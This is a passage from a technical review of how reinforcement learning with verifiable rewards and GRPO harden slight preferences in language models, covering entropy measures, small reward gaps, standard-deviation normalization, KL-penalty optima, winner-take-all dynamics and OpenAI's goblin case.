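Logging entropy only at forking tokens would make a change in method choice slightly easier to see. A 1,000-token answer has about 200 forking tokens, so hardening one choice from 55/45 to 99/1 would lower their average entropy by 0.003 nats. That is five times the drop in the average over all tokens, but still too small to notice on a noisy curve.

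High token entropy also doesn't reliably show where the important choices in an answer are. Entropy can be high when a model chooses among "Let", "Set" and "Suppose", even if all three begin the same method. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) tested ways of choosing points in an answer from which to generate alternative continuations. The tokens with the highest entropy tended to cluster together. Spacing the chosen points at least 10% of the answer's length apart raised the pass rate from 12.0 to 15.3, and choosing them by the entropy of whole sentences worked even better.

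RLVR makes some important changes where entropy is low. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang et al., 2026) compared the next-token distributions of Qwen2.5-32B before and after RLVR. The distributions barely changed at more than 83% of positions after training with *DAPO*, and at more than 98% after training with SimpleRL, which is more conservative. The changes were largest near the start of a response, where a model often commits to an approach. *DAPO* also changed the distributions at many positions where the base model had been confident.

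Entropy doesn't show which option the model prefers, so a preference can reverse at a position where the model is confident without changing the logged entropy. This qualifies the account by Wang and colleagues, who found that RLVR mainly changes the entropy of forking tokens.

Changing a few tokens can change a whole answer. Meng and colleagues had the base model generate answers but replaced fewer than 4% of its tokens with the SimpleRL-trained model's choices. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from about 8% to about 25%, matching the trained model. They chose which tokens to replace by how much the two models' predictions differed, and an entropy log does not record that difference.

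### Useful and useless variety

Average entropy can also fall because the mix of right and wrong answers changes. In an invented example, correct responses average 0.2 nats per token and incorrect ones average 0.4. If accuracy rises from 40% to 80%, the overall average falls by a quarter, from 0.32 to 0.24, although neither group has become less varied.

Yu and colleagues tested whether the two groups differ in this way. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on 8,000 problems, using six algorithms, and sampled responses to a fixed set of 200 prompts during training. Incorrect responses had higher token entropy in all 12 final models. Harder problems could explain this difference, since they produce both more errors and more uncertainty, so Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison within prompts that had at least eight responses of each kind. Incorrect responses again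 had higher entropy in all 12 models, and in 10 of them the confidence interval excluded equality.

Their full breakdown separates several kinds of variety that the average combines:

- uncertainty about whether the answer will be correct
- variety among incorrect responses
- variety among solution methods in correct, validly reasoned responses
- variety in how the model writes out a given method

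Correct answers with faulty reasoning are a further category. Only the loss of solution methods is hardening in the sense of the two-number example. Writing out each method more uniformly would leave the split between A and B intact. Yu and colleagues measured the variety of methods but not the variety within each method, so their results do not show how much of the entropy loss came from more standardized wording.

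They also found no consistent relation between entropy and accuracy. Among the smaller models, the Clip-Cov algorithm had the highest average accuracy, 27.8%, and ended with one of the lowest entropies. GTPO, with almost no entropy left, scored 61.0% on MATH500, against 63.8% for GRPO. These rankings could easily change, because each algorithm ran once per model size and a single problem on an AIME test counts for 3.3 percentage points.

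The number of methods a model retained was a better guide to pass@64, with rank correlations of 0.81 across six small models and 1.00 across five large ones, though with so few models this association is tentative. All the trained models lost between 0.1% and 16% of their variety in method, so entropy and variety both fell, even though entropy was a poor measure of variety.

A separate experiment supports this distinction. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B to find paths between two points in a graph, where several routes were valid. Adding a diversity reward to GRPO made the model use clearly more kinds of route, but token entropy did not distinguish this model from one trained with plain GRPO.

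Self-distillation trains a model to match the predictions it makes after seeing a correct answer. On science questions, it left higher token entropy than GRPO but a lower pass@16, at 78.7% against 83.6% for Qwen3-8B. Pass@16 does not measure how many different methods a model uses, so the graph experiment is more direct evidence about traits.

### Sharpening at sampling time

Lowering the sampling temperature can make a trait look hardened without changing the model's weights. At temperature 0.1, the log-odds of a single-token choice are ten times what they are at temperature 1, so a 55/45 split becomes about 88/12. Returning to temperature 1 restores the 55/45 split. If training hardened the trait, the more lopsided split remains at temperature 1.

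The two effects can also combine. If training moves the split to 75/25 and users sample at temperature 0.5, they see 90/10.

The 88/12 figure holds only when each method has a single opening token. Suppose method B always opens with "Try", at 45%, while method A opens with "Let" at 30% or "Set" at 25%. At temperature 0.1, "Try" rises to 98%. Method A was more common overall, at 55%, but its probability was split between two openings, so low-temperature sampling reverses the preference.

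Karan and Du (2025) prove in *Reasoning with Sampling* that lowering the temperature, which sharpens each next-token choice separately, is not equivalent to sharpening the distribution over whole responses. Sharpening the whole distribution means raising the probability of every complete response to a power and rescaling, which favors openings that lead to a few very probable responses over those that lead to many improbable ones. In a two-token example from *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), answers that begin with an uncertain token get 21% of the probability when whole-answer probabilities are squared and rescaled, but 31% when tokens are sampled at temperature 0.5. The same slight preference can therefore sharpen by different amounts, or even in different directions, depending on the sampling method.

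Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) encountered this effect in their measurements for *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They taught Gemma 3 1B Instruct to answer as "Alice" or "Bob" about equally often. Alice answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, and Bob does the reverse. Reinforcement learning on A questions then raised Alice's rate from about 50% to almost 100%, which should have roughly doubled accuracy on those questions.

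Measured accuracy rose only from 40% to 63%. Barzdukas and colleagues took the names' rates from the model's token probabilities but tested accuracy at temperature 0, which appears to have magnified small imbalances before training began. In preliminary runs at temperature 1, accuracy rose from 30% to 60%.

### Measuring the trait itself

Entropy collapse is neither necessary nor sufficient for a given trait to harden, so detecting hardening requires measuring how often the trait appears. This means sampling responses to the same prompts from each checkpoint at temperature 1, classifying every response, and recording the trait's log-odds for each prompt and on average. Analyzing correct and incorrect responses separately shows whether a shift reflects better accuracy or a change in how the model reaches correct answers.

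The classification depends on the trait. For language, *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* counts the words written in each script. For solution methods, Yu and colleagues group responses by strategy and have people audit the grouping. If one early token reveals the trait, as with Alice and Bob, its probability gives the rate without sampling. *BODHI* instead samples 128 continuations from each of 200 branch points and uses a language model to group them by meaning. This method also works when different wordings lead to the same choice.

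Detecting a slight preference takes many samples. With 100 responses to a prompt, an observed rate of 55% has a standard error of 5 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish it from an even split. The difference reaches two standard errors at about 400 responses.

When a model uses one method almost every time, the rarer method may not appear in the sample at all. If none of n independent responses uses method B, the 95% upper limit on its rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), a formula that Wu and colleagues apply to rare correct answers. After 64 responses that all use method A, method B could still have a rate of up to 4.6%. After 8,192 such responses, the limit is 0.037%.

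## When the preferred behavior earns slightly more reward

Suppose method A earns slightly more reward than method B on the two-number problem. Let δ (delta) be the difference in average reward, and take δ = 0.01 when a correct answer is worth 1. A gap this small could have several sources. Method A might lead to the right numbers 80% of the time and method B 79%. The training setup might add a bonus of 0.01 for a layout that only A's solutions have. Or the checker might misread one in a hundred of B's correct answers because B formats them unusually. (Unless a source is named, the worked figures in this section are calculations for this reference.)

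### How a constant gap moves the log-odds

Let p be the probability of method A, and let a single token decide the method, so that the log-odds of A equal the gap between two logits. Averaged over sampling, an ordinary policy gradient step works as follows:

1. The average reward is r_B + pδ, where r_B is the reward for method B.
2. Relative to this average, method A's advantage is (1 − p)δ and method B's is −pδ.
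3. Each logit changes by the learning rate η times the token's probability times its advantage. A's logit rises by ηp(1 − p)δ, and B's falls by the same amount.
4. The log-odds of A therefore change by 2ηp(1 − p)δ.

The factor p(1 − p) is positive for any mixture of the two methods, so the change always has the same sign as δ. While the gap lasts, every step shifts the mixture further toward A, even past 75/25 or 90/10. If the model began at 45/55, A would still overtake B, only later.

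*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) proves the same result for any number of outcomes. The log ratio of two outcomes' probabilities changes at a rate equal to the first outcome's probability times its advantage, minus the same product for the second. With the natural policy gradient, the log-odds rise by ηδ at every step, whatever the value of p. The table shows how long each version takes with δ = 0.01 and η = 0.1. The learning rate is arbitrary, so the ratios between the entries matter more than the entries themselves.

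| From 55/45 to | Steps, ordinary gradient | Steps, natural gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 75/25 | 2,030 | 900 |
| 90/10 | 6,240 | 2,000 |
| 99/1 | 53,700 | 4,400 |
| 99.9/0.1 | 506,000 | 6,700 |

Doubling δ halves every number in the table. Starting from 45/55 instead would add about 800 steps to the ordinary gradient's column.

With only two outcomes, the update toward A grows with A's probability only until A reaches 50%. This differs from the feedback loop that Sinha and colleagues describe, in which an outcome's growing probability makes its next update larger until collapse is inevitable. Above 50%, A makes up most of the average that its own reward is compared with, so its advantage shrinks faster than its probability grows. At 99/1, the log-odds move 25 times more slowly than at 55/45. Training still pushes A's probability up, but a run of ordinary length could end with the preference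 only partly hardened.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) derives the same p(1 − p) factor for correct and incorrect answers and tests which kind training favors when the checker makes mistakes. Qwen2.5-3B was trained with GRPO on Python problems, using a checker with controlled error rates. Accuracy rose when correct programs passed more often than wrong ones, and fell when wrong programs passed more often. In either case, the paper's equations predict that the error rates change how fast the model learns but not where it ends up. By the same reasoning, a checker that errs equally often on both methods would shrink an accuracy gap between them without reversing it. However, the experiment compared right answers with wrong ones, which usually differ greatly in reward, so it did not test whether a gap of 0.01 stands out from the randomness of small groups.

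The gap may also change during training. A fixed bonus stays at 0.01, but an accuracy gap disappears if the model learns to avoid B's mistakes.

### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

Because of this division in GRPO, the effect of a bonus depends on how much the other rewards in the group vary. Suppose a wrong answer earns 0, a correct answer earns 1, and a correct answer that uses method A earns 1.01. The table compares two groups of eight rollouts.

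| | Half correct | All correct |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | two of 1.01, two of 1, four of 0 | four of 1.01, four of 1 |
| Standard deviation | 0.5025 | 0.005 |
| Advantage of a correct A answer | +1.01 | +1 |
| Advantage of a correct B answer | +0.99 | −1 |
| Gap after division | 0.02 | 2 |
| Gap without division | 0.01 | 0.01 |

In the half-correct group, most of the variation in reward is between right and wrong answers, and the bonus shifts the advantage by only 0.02. Training reinforces a correct answer by method B almost as strongly as one by method A. In the all-correct group, the bonus is the only difference in reward. Half the answers lie δ/2 above the mean and half δ/2 below it, and the standard deviation is also δ/2, so the advantages are +1 and −1 for any δ, even 0.0001. A correct answer by method B therefore gets the same penalty as a wrong answer in the half-correct group.

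If a share s of an all-correct group earns the bonus, the gap is 1 / √(s(1 − s)). This is 2 for an even split and about 3 when seven answers use A and one uses B, so the penalty on each B answer grows as B becomes rarer. Once a group contains only A answers, all the advantages are zero. On a problem that the model always solves, moving from 55/45 to 99/1 would take roughly 220 steps with groups of eight and the ordinary gradient at η = 0.1. It would take more than 50,000 steps without the division.

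Smaller groups can make the effect more extreme. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that normalizing rewards in a group of two keeps only the sign of their difference. Two correct answers that differ by a bonus of 0.01 therefore get the same advantages as a correct answer and an incorrect one.

An accuracy gap is magnified far less, because every correct answer earns exactly 1 and an all-correct group has no reward differences to magnify. With groups of eight, a one-percentage-point difference in success rate shifts the average advantage by about 0.019 when half of all answers are correct, and by about 0.026 when A never fails and B fails 1% of the time. The hundredfold magnification therefore requires a reward that varies among answers that are all correct or all incorrect, such as one for format, length or style. Discarding every prompt whose answers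 are all correct, as Cui and colleagues did, avoids the most extreme case.

### Removing the division

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls the uneven weighting of prompts caused by the division a "question-level difficulty bias". The paper derives the policy gradient from the average reward and shows that the standard deviation does not belong in it. Its variant, Dr. GRPO, uses only the reward minus the group mean, which keeps the gap at 0.01 in both groups above. The bonus still favors A at every step, but its effect is now proportional to its size.

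Dr. GRPO also drops the division by response length. Liu and colleagues point out that this division makes training favor shorter answers among the correct ones. If a correct solution takes 400 tokens by method A and 500 by method B, each token of the A solution gets 25% more weight in the update. The algorithm can thus favor method A even if the checker gives both solutions the same reward.

The Dr. GRPO experiments measured response length and accuracy under ordinary right-or-wrong rewards. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, Dr. GRPO made incorrect responses much shorter while reasoning performance stayed about the same. Testing how the division affects small bonuses would require training with graded rewards.

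*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) is the most direct test. Wang trained language models to complete household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based environment, with a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure. The models could also earn a bonus of up to 0.1 per attempt when their predictions of what they would observe next became more accurate. But when every attempt in a group failed, most of the variation in reward came from this bonus, and the division magnified it as in the all-correct example.

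Wang then varied the weight of the extra reward:

| Weight of the extra reward | Typical size of the magnified advantages | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.3 | 1.0% |
| 0.03 | 9.1 | 0.0% |
| 0.1 | 7.2 | 1.0% |

A tenfold change in the weight made no clear difference. In the collapsed runs, the models predicted their observations almost perfectly but completed hardly any tasks. Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored the success rate to its level in training without the extra reward. The advantages are larger than those in the example because the software normalized up to about 200 individual steps together instead of eight whole answers.

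The runs also included a small penalty for invalid actions, which the division could magnify. Runs with that penalty but no prediction reward did not collapse, so the penalty alone does not explain the result. Wang's model improved its predictions in ways that hurt its performance on the task, whereas methods A and B both solve the problem. The experiment therefore shows how strongly a small reward can affect training, but not how a slight preference between two good methods develops.

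Magnifying a small reward can also be useful. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (Gwak and Ritter, 2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on 30 AIME problems without reference answers. Each answer earned +1 if it agreed with the most common answer in its group and −1 if it didn't. Answers that agreed also received an adjustment of at most 0.05 in either direction, which favored certain patterns in the model's token probabilities. The paper shows that the adjustment's weight approximately cancels when the whole group agrees. Average accuracy on four benchmarks ended about two percentage points higher than without the adjustment.

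Whether magnifying small reward differences helps seems to depend on how reliable they are. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 to a group with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. After normalization, both groups have advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22. In the paper's training runs, removing the division by the standard deviation led to faster improvement and higher peak rewards.

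*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each reward as true quality plus noise. When answers are nearly equal in quality, the division mostly magnifies the noise. Removing the division improved both quality and diversity when a reward model scored the answers, but made little difference when rewards were sparse and noise-free. This suggests that the division matters most for hardening when a graded reward gives different scores to answers that are about equally good.

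### The optimum under a KL penalty

Without a KL penalty, a constant gap keeps pushing the log-odds upward forever. A penalty gives them somewhere to stop. Let p_ref be the reference model's probability of using method A, and β the weight of the penalty. Training then maximizes

pδ − β × [p ln(p / p_ref) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − p_ref))]

At the maximum, a small change in p makes no difference to the total. Setting the derivative to zero gives

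δ = β × [ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(p_ref / (1 − p_ref))]

and therefore

log-odds at the optimum = reference log-odds + δ/β

Equivalently, the optimal odds are the reference odds multiplied by exp(δ/β). With a reference split of 55/45, the optimal share of method A is:

| β | δ = 0.001 | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55.2% | 57.5% | 76.9% |
| 0.04 | 55.6% | 61.1% | 93.7% |
| 0.01 | 57.5% | 76.9% | 99.996% |
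| 0.001 | 76.9% | 99.996% | almost exactly 100% |

Only the ratio δ/β matters, so the diagonals of the table repeat. We can check the middle column with a move from 55/45 to 99/1, which has a divergence of 0.54 nats and raises the average reward by 0.44 × 0.01 = 0.0044. With β = 0.001, the penalty is 0.00054, about an eighth of the gain. With β = 0.01, the penalty is 0.0054, which is more than the gain.

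If the rewards are equal, δ is zero and the optimum keeps the reference odds whatever the value of β. (Without a penalty, equally rewarded behaviors follow a different course, described in the next section.)

The formula assumes that every answer by method A earns δ more than every answer by method B. This is true if A earns a bonus, but not if A is only correct more often. If A is right 80% of the time and B 79%, the best policy under a weak penalty avoids both methods' wrong answers and keeps the correct ones in their original proportions. A's share is then 55.3%, hardly more than before. The accuracy gap can still push the model toward A during training if the model learns which method to use before it learns to avoid the mistakes.

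Training may also stop before it reaches the optimum. With the natural gradient, the remaining distance to the optimal log-odds shrinks by a fraction ηβ at each step. At η = 0.1 and β = 0.001, covering the first 63% of the distance takes about 10,000 steps.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also make the KL penalty far too weak, even if it looks adequate for the original rewards. In GRPO the penalty is a separate term, so the division magnifies the bonus but not the penalty. With β = 0.04, as in *DeepSeekMath*, an advantage gap of 0.02 gives an optimum of about 67%. On problems that the model always solves, with groups of eight, the bonus and the penalty balance only at log-odds of about 66, where method B would practically never appear.

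*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue that a KL penalty prevents collapse, since the optimum gives a nonzero probability to everything the reference model can produce. That probability is indeed nonzero, but it can be very small. At β = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, method B keeps a probability of 0.004%, or about one answer in 27,000.

### Experiments on the KL optimum

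GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) draw the opposite conclusion from this formula in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They argue that even a perfect optimizer would often lose variety, because the policy that maximizes the training objective often has little of it. With β = 0.001, which they describe as common, and two answers that the reference model considers equally likely, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better answer about 10^43 times as probable. They note that reward differences have the same exponential effect when an entropy bonus replaces the KL penalty.

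They also analyze the forward KL divergence, which averages over the reference model's answers instead of the policy's and leads to a different optimum. For a 55/45 start and δ = 0.01, their equation gives method A about 74% at β = 0.01 and 96% at β = 0.001. The preference hardens in the same direction as under the usual penalty, but less. This could matter for GRPO because some implementations may estimate the forward divergence by accident, according to work they cite.

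The first experiments used a distribution over 100 tokens, small enough to compare the trained distribution with the exact optimum. With a small β, the trained distribution concentrated on the token with the highest reward. In another example, one likely group of tokens earned 0.75 and a less likely group earned 1.0. The formula predicts that the preference between the groups switches at β ≈ 0.132, and the trained distributions switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

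They then asked Qwen2.5-3B to produce a random integer, either 1 or 2, and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across several values of β and repeated runs, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing a single number, in most cases 1, which the model had favored before training.

This result shows how easily training can remove variety, but it doesn't fit the formula well. Both numbers earned the same reward, so the optimum would have kept their original odds. A complete collapse means that either the model was already very unlikely to produce the other number or training missed the optimum. Unchanged odds in favor of 1 also can't explain why some runs settled on 2. Chance in sampling is a more likely cause.

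GX-Chen and colleagues found stronger evidence that tiny reward differences matter by modifying the reward. They raised the reward for less likely good answers just enough to cancel the reference model's preference. For a 55/45 split and β = 0.001, this takes a bonus of only 0.0002 for method B. In the integer task, many runs with the modified reward produced 1 and 2 about equally often and still learned the format.

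They also tested the modification on two practical tasks. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts using scores from a reward model. The forward-KL version of the method averaged 4.62 distinct kinds of answer, compared with 4.01 before training and 3.96 under GRPO, although one of the three diversity measures stayed below its starting value. In drug discovery, the modified reward raised the average number of unique high-scoring molecules from 6,569 to 6,834 on one task, while broader measures of molecular variety were about the same or mixed. These results show that changing rewards can preserve some variety, but they don't track how a preference such as 55/45 develops when one behavior earns slightly more.

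### OpenAI's goblin case

In one case from commercial training, a reward spread a trait that nobody intended to encourage. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. A further rise with GPT-5.4 led the company to look for the cause.

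The mentions were concentrated in "Nerdy", an optional personality with instructions to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The word therefore appeared about 78 times as often per response in Nerdy as elsewhere.

OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style favored answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined. This matches the first step of the two-method example, in which one of two ways of answering a prompt earns more reward on average and becomes more common.

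The habit also spread beyond the prompts where the reward applied. As mentions increased in training samples with the Nerdy prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. A model uses the same weights for every prompt, so what it learns on some prompts can affect its answers to others. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. The examples included text written by earlier models, and OpenAI found many creature words in the examples for GPT-5.5.

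OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of creatures dropped in GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also removed the reward that favored creature words and filtered such words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI also instructed its coding tool, Codex, to avoid the subject. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which also rules out raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons unless they are clearly relevant.

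The case differs from RLVR hardening in that the reward was for style, not for an answer that a program could verify. OpenAI did not report policy entropy, so the case provides no evidence that entropy collapse was involved. OpenAI also didn't say how large the reward difference was or whether training divided the rewards by a group's standard deviation. The difference may not have been slight, since OpenAI says it gave "particularly high rewards" to creature metaphors.

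The habit never became near-certain either. Even if every Nerdy response had mentioned a goblin, the word would have appeared in only about 3.7% of all ChatGPT responses and 1.3% of those outside Nerdy, counting each response at most once. OpenAI published relative rises of 175% and 52% but did not give the starting rate. The case supports the claim that a consistent reward advantage can make a trait more common and that the trait can spread to other settings, but it does not show a preference hardening toward 100%.

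## When two behaviors earn the same reward

Now suppose that methods A and B earn exactly the same reward, with no bonus for either and no difference in accuracy. Under a KL penalty, the optimum keeps the original 55/45 split. Without a penalty, ordinary policy gradient training doesn't. As long as the model still fails sometimes, the average training step widens the lead of whichever method is already more common, so a head start alone can harden a preference. (Unless a source is named, the worked figures in this section are calculations for this reference.)

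### Why a head start grows

Barzdukas and colleagues proved this for a policy that chooses among a fixed set of options, each with its own logit. Their amplification result concerns two options that share the highest reward while at least one other option earns less. The ratio of the more likely option's probability to the less likely one's then rises throughout training. The argument takes four steps:

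1. As in the previous section, an ordinary policy gradient step changes an option's logit by η times its probability times its advantage.
2. Methods A and B earn the same reward, so they have the same advantage, a. It is positive because the worse option pulls the average reward below the maximum.
3. A's logit therefore rises by η p_A a and B's by η p_B a. The gap between them, which is the log-odds of A against B, changes by η a (p_A − p_B).
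4. If A starts out more likely, this change is positive. A wider gap keeps A more likely, so the next change is positive too.

In terms of rollouts, each correct answer gets the same reinforcement whichever method it uses, but method A appears in more of them.

This short proof comes from Geodesic, an AI safety research group, in a 2026 post on toy models of reinforcement learning. The original proof is longer but gives an exact formula. For each option, let v = exp(−z), where z is its logit. Options with equal rewards have v values that fall at the same rate, so the difference c = v_B − v_A never changes. The ratio of the probabilities is

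p_A / p_B = v_B / v_A = 1 + c / v_A

and it rises as v_A falls. Suppose a model uses method A in 5.5% of its answers and method B in 4.5%, and fails in the other 90%. If each logit is the logarithm of its option's probability, v_A is 18.2, v_B is 22.2 and c is 4.04. The ratio starts at 1.22, reaches 2 when v_A has fallen to 4.04, and reaches 99 when v_A has fallen to 0.041.

Barzdukas and colleagues left open whether the ratio grows without limit or levels off. A further step seems to settle the question for their model. The changes in the logits sum to zero because the probability-weighted advantages do. Their proof shows that the logits of the worse options fall without limit, so the logit of the leading option must rise without limit. That drives v_A to zero, and the ratio grows forever unless there is an exact tie at the start.

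### Competition among correct methods under GRPO

Rad and colleagues had already reached the same conclusion for right-or-wrong rewards under GRPO. They treat each recurring way of answering a prompt as one option and follow the mixture of methods within the correct answers. If y_j is the share of correct answers that use method j, its average rate of change is

dy_j/dt = κ y_j (y_j − Σ y_i²)

The sum Σ y_i² is the chance that two randomly chosen correct answers use the same method. It is also the threshold a method's share must exceed for that share to grow. For a 55/45 split the threshold is 0.505, so A grows and B shrinks. With three methods at 40%, 35% and 25%, the threshold is 0.345, so the first two grow and the third shrinks. As the first method grows, the threshold rises above the second method's share, which then shrinks as well. The order of the methods never changes, and the method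 that started out most common eventually supplies all the correct answers. Rad and colleagues call this "winner-take-all" behavior.

The factor κ sets the speed:

κ = η J f (1 − f) / σ

Here f is the probability of failing, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and J is the rate at which the checker accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. A less reliable checker slows the change in the mixture, but the same method still gains share as long as J is positive. If the steps are small, clipping has no effect to a first approximation. When the model no longer fails, κ is zero and the mixture stops changing.

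The wrong answers move the other way. Training penalizes the most common mistake most often, so the remaining mistakes become more evenly spread.

The experiments in *Rate or Fate?* did not record which correct method became dominant, so the winner-take-all result is a prediction from the equations.

### Two correct methods and one way to fail

Suppose a model can solve a task by two correct methods and can fail in only one way. To measure how far a slight preference between the methods has hardened by the time the model has learned the task, let s be the total probability of success, and let m be the difference between the two methods' probabilities, divided by s. If correct answers split 55/45 between the methods, m = 0.1.

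1. Averaged over sampling, the logits of A, B and the failing option change in the proportions (1 + m)/2, (1 − m)/2 and −1. This holds with or without division by the standard deviation, and for any group size, because those only scale all three changes together.
2. Let D be the size of the common factor. The log-odds of A against B then rise at the rate D m, and so m rises at the rate D m (1 − m²)/2.
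3. The log-odds of success rise at the rate D (3 + m²)/2.
4. Dividing the third step by the second removes D and leaves (3 + m²) / (m (1 − m²)), which is how fast the log-odds of success rise as m grows. Integrating this expression shows that m³ / (1 − m²)² stays proportional to s / (1 − s) throughout training.

The table shows results for a problem that the model initially solves 10% of the time. The step counts are for GRPO with groups of eight and, as before, an arbitrary learning rate of 0.1.

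| Success rate | Method A's share of correct answers | Approximate steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 0 |
| 50% | 60% | 40 |
| 90% | 70% | 80 |
| 99% | 83% | 310 |
| 99.9% | 93% | 2,200 |
| 99.99% | 97.5% | 20,000 |

The preference hardens, but much more slowly than accuracy improves. When the model solves the problem nine times out of ten, method B still provides almost a third of the correct answers. Its share would fall to 1% only when the model failed about once in 65,000 answers.

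The process slows because it depends on failures. At a success rate of 99%, about 92% of groups of eight contain only correct answers, and every answer in those groups has zero advantage. *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that under the ordinary softmax policy gradient, the distance from the maximum reward shrinks only in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of steps. The proof covers a problem with one best option, but the last rows of the table follow nearly the same rule, since cutting failures to a tenth takes about nine times as many steps.

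The outcome also depends heavily on the starting point:

| Initial success rate | Initial split | Ways to fail | A's share at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55/45 | 1 | 93% |
| 10% | 55/45 | 1 | 83% |
| 50% | 55/45 | 1 | 71% |
| 90% | 55/45 | 1 | 61% |
| 10% | 51/49 | 1 | 59% |
| 10% | 75/25 | 1 | 98% |
| 10% | 55/45 | 10, equally likely | 99.4% |

Difficult problems harden a preference much more than easy ones do, because the model spends longer learning them. A 51/49 preference barely grows in the time it takes a 75/25 preference to become nearly certain.

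The last row uses a more general formula. With M equally likely ways to fail, m^(1 + 2/M) / (1 − m²)^(1 + 1/M) stays proportional to s / (1 − s). When failures are spread over many options, training pushes each one down only slightly. Reaching 99% success then takes more reinforcement of the correct methods, all of which widens A's lead. A's lead therefore grows least when there is only one way to fail. Wrong answers to real problems usually vary, so the first table would underestimate A's lead if the model's other assumptions held.

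### An update that leaves the split alone

The natural policy gradient doesn't multiply the advantage by the option's probability, so it removes the effect completely. Methods A and B have the same advantage, so their logits rise by the same amount and the split stays at 55/45 while the success rate goes from 10% to 99.99%. Barzdukas and colleagues note this, as do Rad and colleagues, who add that only sampling randomness would then move the split.

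The most serious objection to treating amplification as a general law of RLVR is that amplification depends on the update rule. With the same rewards, starting policy and final accuracy, one rule can harden a preference while another preserves it. The ordinary gradient hardens the preference because it gives larger updates to more probable options. Whether the same happens in a language model depends on how closely its real updates resemble the ordinary gradient.

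Real training fits neither rule exactly. It usually uses an optimizer such as Adam, which rescales the step for each weight according to the size of recent gradients. An extreme version that used only the sign of each logit's gradient would raise the logits of A and B equally and leave the ratio of their probabilities unchanged, as the natural gradient does. But Adam adjusts a language model's weights rather than its logits, and one weight affects many options at once, so this calculation doesn't show what Adam does to a trait. Geodesic also cautions that its figures rely on the softmax form of the policy, and that toy models do not prove that the same effects occur in language models.

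Reward-weighted self-training also preserves the split, but for a different reason. In this method, the model samples answers, weights them by reward and learns to imitate them. Wang and colleagues show that each round's target probability for an answer is its old probability times its reward, divided by the average reward. If the model fits this target fully before sampling again, two equally rewarded methods keep their ratio. A model that repeatedly learned to copy its own correct answers would therefore stay at 55/45, apart from sampling error.

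### Mistakes inside a method

Another weakness of the table of options is that it treats failure as a separate choice that competes with A and B. In the two-number problem, the model chooses a method with its first token, and if it fails, it does so later through an arithmetic slip.

If both methods succeed equally often, the openings "Let" and "Try" have the same advantage, which is zero here because no third opening does worse. The average update to the choice of method is therefore also zero, however often the model fails, so the amplification proof doesn't apply to the opening token.

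A head start can still matter indirectly, through practice. Method A appears in more rollouts, so the model gets more updates on how to avoid A's mistakes. A's accuracy then improves slightly faster than B's, which creates a real difference in reward. In a numerical calculation with the ordinary gradient, both methods start at 50% accuracy with a 55/45 split, and the model learns to avoid each method's mistakes separately. A's share is a little over 70% when overall success reaches 99%. That is close to the 71% in the table above, although the mechanism is different.

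The calculation assumes that practice with one method doesn't help the other. In a language model, the same weights do the arithmetic for both, so learning to multiply correctly while factoring should also reduce slips when using the quadratic formula. If all of the improvement carried over, no accuracy gap would open and the split would stay the same. These two methods share a lot of arithmetic, but two programming languages might have less in common, so a preference between them could harden more.

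Shared weights can also spread a preference from one problem to similar ones. A preference that grew on hard problems, where training has the most to correct, might then appear on easy problems that would have produced little hardening by themselves. The equations treat each prompt separately, so they cannot predict how much a preference will spread.

### Rewards that are only nearly equal

Exact equality is unusual, so a head start matters in practice only if it can outweigh small differences in reward.

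Early in training it can outweigh large ones. In the main example, with 10% success and a 55/45 split, B's correct answers would have to earn about 0.20 more than A's to stop A's lead from growing. Most of the policy's probability is still on failures, so both methods have large advantages, and A's higher probability counts for more than B's slightly higher reward. Further along the same path, the required difference becomes much smaller:

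| Success rate | Extra reward B would need to stop A's lead from growing |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.09 |
| 99% | 0.024 |
| 99.9% | 0.007 |
| 99.99% | 0.002 |

Division by the standard deviation can make the late figures smaller still, because most groups of eight contain only correct answers by then.

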